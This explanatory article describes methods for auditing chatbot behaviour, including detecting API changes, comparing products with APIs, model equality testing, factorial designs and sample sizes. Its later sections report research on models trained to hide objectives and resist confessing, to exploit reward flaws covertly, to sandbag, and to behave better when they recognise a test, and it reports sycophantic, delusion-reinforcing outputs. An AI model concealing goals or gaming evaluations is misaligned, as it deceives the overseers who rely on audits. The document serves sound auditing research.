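The test's extreme sensitivity is also a weakness. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could cause a detectable shift, so a detected change may have nothing to do with ideology, and someone has to read the replies to find out. An auditor who checks 20 topics a week at the 0.05 threshold should expect about one false alarm a week, even if the company changes nothing.

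A bigger problem for tracing causes is that new weights would trigger the same alarm as a new prompt. Kröger and Barkett assumed that the model stayed fixed, which an outsider usually can't check. Other change detectors have the same limit. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that uses the token probabilities some APIs return and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) defines its problem as deciding whether the weights are the same on two dates, but it also counts system prompt edits as changes and aims to detect changes of any origin. An auditor can use these tools to decide when to investigate, but not to determine whether the prompt or the weights changed.

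### The same model through the API

An auditor can write the system prompt when using the model through an API. If the model compliments readers even with an empty prompt, the library's prompt isn't necessary for the behaviour. If the compliments appear only when the prompt contains a particular sentence, that sentence is a cause, at least for this model. But the product may behave differently from the API, even when both use a model with the same name.

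Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching models on the companies' APIs. They asked 858 questions on general ability and several hundred on social bias, sycophancy and knowledge, each five times. Every question went into a fresh browser and a new chat, with memory off, and the product and the API received it within seconds of each other. The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Two API runs of the same question also agreed (both right or both wrong) 2.1 points more often than two product runs. For ChatGPT, the gap between product and API was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

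The differences can be much larger in longer conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns with each of GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Research assistants graded each reply for behaviours such as flattery, reinforcing delusions and referring the user to help. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so an auditor can't apply a standard correction to API results. The sample is small and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviours), but the main results held whichever grader's scores Kirgis and colleagues used.

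The product's hidden instructions, router, filters and settings could all contribute to the gap between the product and the API models. Wang and colleagues tried to close it by giving the API models system prompts that outsiders had circulated. On two of the benchmarks they also varied temperature, top-p and the amount of reasoning. These changes affected some results but didn't reliably remove the gap. The prompt may still matter, because the circulated versions may have been incomplete or out of date.

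The date of a test also matters. Kirgis and colleagues tested one API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. The endpoints they used have names ending in "latest", so OpenAI can put a new model behind them. A dated name is safer, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out that a company may still change the software, the hardware or the model itself behind a name that suggests a fixed version.

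### Is it the same model?

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for whether an API serves the model it claims to. The auditor collects replies from a trusted copy of the model and from the API, using the same prompts and settings. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two replies from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ two from the API, and $k$ the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

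$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z, z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y, z)]$$

If two trusted replies match at 12 positions on average, two API replies match at 14, and one of each match at 9, then $D = 12 + 14 - 2 \times 9 = 8$. When both sources give the same replies with the same probabilities, $D$ differs from zero only by chance.

With 25 prompts and ten short replies to each, the test detected changes such as watermarking or storing the weights less precisely a median of 77.4 per cent of the time. It also detected fine-tuning. After a model was trained on code, its continuations of Wikipedia articles changed enough for the test to detect.

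Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights that Meta had released. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. These services have had two years to change, so the figures are weak evidence about today's market. But each audit cost less than a dollar, so an auditor can easily repeat it.

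The test works best for open models, whose weights can serve as the trusted copy. For Claude or GPT, an outsider can only compare the API's current replies with ones saved earlier. A pass also applies only to the kinds of prompt tested. Amazon's endpoint for Llama 3 8B passed with Wikipedia text and programming tasks but failed with ordinary instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on unofficial resellers of model access and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the official model on maths and science questions. An auditor who buys access from a reseller without checking it could therefore study the wrong model. That paper too warns against treating a pass as a guarantee.

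### Search and memory switched off

If turning memory off stops the compliments, saved notes are the likely cause. The auditor can check by asking the same questions from a new account, which has no notes, and then adding the suspect note to see whether the compliments return.

Search is harder to isolate. Anthropic uses different system prompts for chats with search on, so switching it off removes the web pages but can also change the instructions. Some products don't offer a switch. Wang and colleagues couldn't turn off Gemini's search, so they added a request not to use it, which a model may ignore.

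An auditor can run a cleaner test by saving the pages that the chatbot cited, putting them into an API request with a fixed prompt, and then removing or editing one page at a time. This tests the effect of the text itself, though the product may have given the model only extracts of those pages, or other pages that the chatbot didn't cite.

Comparing the product with the API over time can also help, as it did in autumn 2025, when Grok's behaviour changed on the web but not through the API.

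### Changing the prompt and the model together

Now suppose the auditor has ruled out memory and search. The library had added "Be warm and encouraging" to its prompt in the same week that its supplier replaced the model. The auditor gets access to both models, runs each with both prompts, and counts the replies that contain a compliment:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 2% | 12% |
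| New prompt | 3% | 30% |

With the old model, the new prompt adds 1 point. With the old prompt, the new model adds 10. Together these separate changes come to 11 points, but making both changes raises the rate from 2 to 30 per cent, or 28 points. The other 17 come from the interaction, meaning that each change has a bigger effect when the other is present. If $p_{ij}$ is the rate with prompt $i$ and model $j$, and 0 stands for old and 1 for new, the interaction is

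$$I = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00} = 30 - 3 - 12 + 2 = 17$$

An auditor can't say how much the prompt contributed without naming the model, because the prompt added 1 percentage point on the old model and 18 on the new one. If the library restores its old prompt, compliments fall from 30 to 12 per cent, and the prompt appears to be the cause. If the supplier restores the old model instead, they fall to 3 per cent, and the model appears to be the cause. The library and the supplier would each be right about the effect of their own fix.

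Part of the interaction comes from measuring in percentage points. The new prompt multiplies the odds of a compliment by about 1.5 on the old model. If it did the same on the new model, the rate would be about 17 per cent, 4 points more than the 13 we get by adding the separate effects. The actual rate is 30 per cent, so the new model does respond more strongly to the instruction. Perhaps its training rewarded friendliness, and the word "warm" brings this out. The formatting prompt that brought out malicious answers in Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuned models is a more extreme case of such an interaction.

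An outside auditor who watches only the live product sees the rate go from 2 per cent to 30 per cent. With API access to the new model, the auditor can also measure the 12 per cent, which is enough to show that removing the instruction would help. But measuring the 3 per cent requires running the old model with the new instruction, which it never had in the product. Without that figure, the auditor can't calculate the interaction or tell whether the new instruction would have been harmless if the supplier had kept the old model.

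### How many replies are enough?

A behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of replies will be absent from a batch of 50 about 36 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 150 replies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Comparing two rates takes more. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of replies needed for each combination is roughly

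$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

In the library's case, about 80 replies per combination would be enough to detect the prompt's effect on the new model (12 against 30 per cent), but detecting its effect on the old model (2 against 3 per cent) would take about 3,800. The interaction, which is the difference between these two effects, is also hard to measure precisely because its estimate combines the random errors of four rates. With 100 replies per combination, the estimate would be 17 percentage points, give or take 12, and with 400 the margin would shrink to about 6.

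These figures assume that the replies are independent. If the auditor asks ten questions 40 times each, that makes 400 replies, but a question about poetry may attract compliments every time and one about parking never. With a correlation of $\rho$ between replies to the same question and $m$ replies per question, the effective sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

For $\rho = 0.2$, the 400 replies give only as much information as about 45 independent ones. Asking many different questions a few times each, as Wang and colleagues did, is usually better. Repeating one question helps measure how much its answers vary, but gives little information about other questions.

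Someone also has to decide what counts as a compliment. Missing a few does little harm to the comparison if the mistakes are equally common in every cell. But if the new model writes in a chattier style and the grader mistakes this for flattery, the grading can create a false effect. The auditor can reduce this risk by hiding from the grader which prompt and model produced each reply, and by having people check a sample.

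### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) shows what an outsider can learn from two model versions. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six models on five topics, from abortion to pineapple on pizza. In most of them, a scripted user revealed a view on the topic through small talk, asked a direct question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for an answer. Only the user's views changed between scripts, and each combination of model, topic and user had 50 conversations.

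Two of the six models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also served as graders. They scored every answer and recorded refusals separately. For abortion, the scale ran from 0 (it should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The graders agreed on 93.9 per cent of the answers. Each graded some of its own answers, but the main results held with either grader's scores alone. On a sample of answers, their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with a human coder's, which is good but leaves room for error.

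Recording refusals separately showed that Claude Opus 4.8 treated users unequally on abortion. It took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5 per cent or less of its answers to everyone else. An audit that scored each refusal as a neutral 5 would have missed this and rated the model as neutral.

Timoneda had used the same abortion scripts with Grok 3 in February 2026, and compared the results with those for Grok 4.3 in July. With refusals scored as 5, the average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok 3 took a position, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strong liberals and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Those averages rest on few answers (only 23 for strong liberals), because Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user pressed a second time. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservatives, scoring 0.83 with strong ones, but its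 answers to strong liberals scored between 3.9 and 4.7. It also answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had.

The behaviour clearly changed, but Timoneda says that outsiders can't see why. He reached the closed models through their APIs, so the system prompt of the Grok app is an unlikely cause. The users didn't change either, because they followed the same scripts. That leaves the weights, the text that xAI adds to API requests, or both. To separate them, an auditor would want to run Grok 3 with the text added for Grok 4.3, but Grok 3 is no longer available. Timoneda could compare the versions only because he had saved the earlier conversations.

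The audit used APIs, which also limits how far its findings apply to consumer products. Timoneda describes the models as deployed systems, but given the gaps that Wang and Kirgis found, the same scripts might produce different results in the ChatGPT or Grok apps.

### Training data and weights

When a behaviour persists with a plain prompt, no search and no memory, the weights are the likely source. Finding out what put it there requires access to the training process. OpenAI, for example, traced the source of its models' goblin habit using training records that no outsider has. The most convincing test is to retrain the model without the suspect data or reward, but for a large model this is expensive even for its developer.

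An auditor may also want to know whether a model has learned something that nobody has noticed. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group tries to find it. In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit flaws in how training scores replies, and to conceal that it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

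Four teams are too few for comparing methods, and people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, by either a weaker or a stronger method.

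The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each target model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after every run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. When it could only write system prompts and chat with the target, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0 per cent, used a second model to write many openings of ordinary text that the target then continued without any conversation markers. Another tool, which made the target write the user's next message, led to success in 53.2 per cent of runs.

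That second tool worked particularly well on models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this behaviour by chatting. But when the targets wrote the user's messages, they invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed up this clue and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

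Tools that read or changed the models' activations did worse than these, even though they need much deeper access. One tool added a vector to the activations to make the models more honest. It lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the investigator wasted time on them. In other cases a tool produced a useful clue, but the investigator couldn't interpret it. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

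These results don't show that a chat window is enough. To make a model continue raw text or write the user's turn, an auditor must control the markers in the input, which consumer products don't allow. The results also depended heavily on the training. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a real auditor would have to investigate the nine wrong ones. Researchers deliberately gave each model one narrow behaviour, which may be easier to find than a habit that built up gradually over ordinary training.

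### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when the conversation looks like a test. Suppose it recognises a share $a$ of the test conversations and never shows the behaviour in those. If the true rate is $p$, the auditor will measure

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1 - a)\,p$$

If an old model flatters 10 per cent of users and recognises no tests, its measured rate is 10 per cent. If a new model flatters 16 per cent of users but recognises half of the tests and doesn't flatter in those, its measured rate is 8 per cent. The auditor would report an improvement even though flattery had become more common. Comparing two prompts on the same model is less risky, but a prompt that mentions an evaluation could cause the same problem.

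Researchers have built models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation, and others that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify the underperforming models. These artificial cases show that the problem is possible, but not how much it distorts audits of ordinary chatbots.

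Auditors can make their tests look more like normal use. Timoneda's scripted users explain why a topic is on their minds before asking about it, which is more natural than a bare questionnaire item. For the library, an auditor could reuse real readers' questions, with their permission and without their names. The auditor could also ask each question twice, once as an obvious test item and once as an ordinary message. A large difference between the answers would suggest that the model responds differently to tests, although a model that detected both versions as tests would show no difference.
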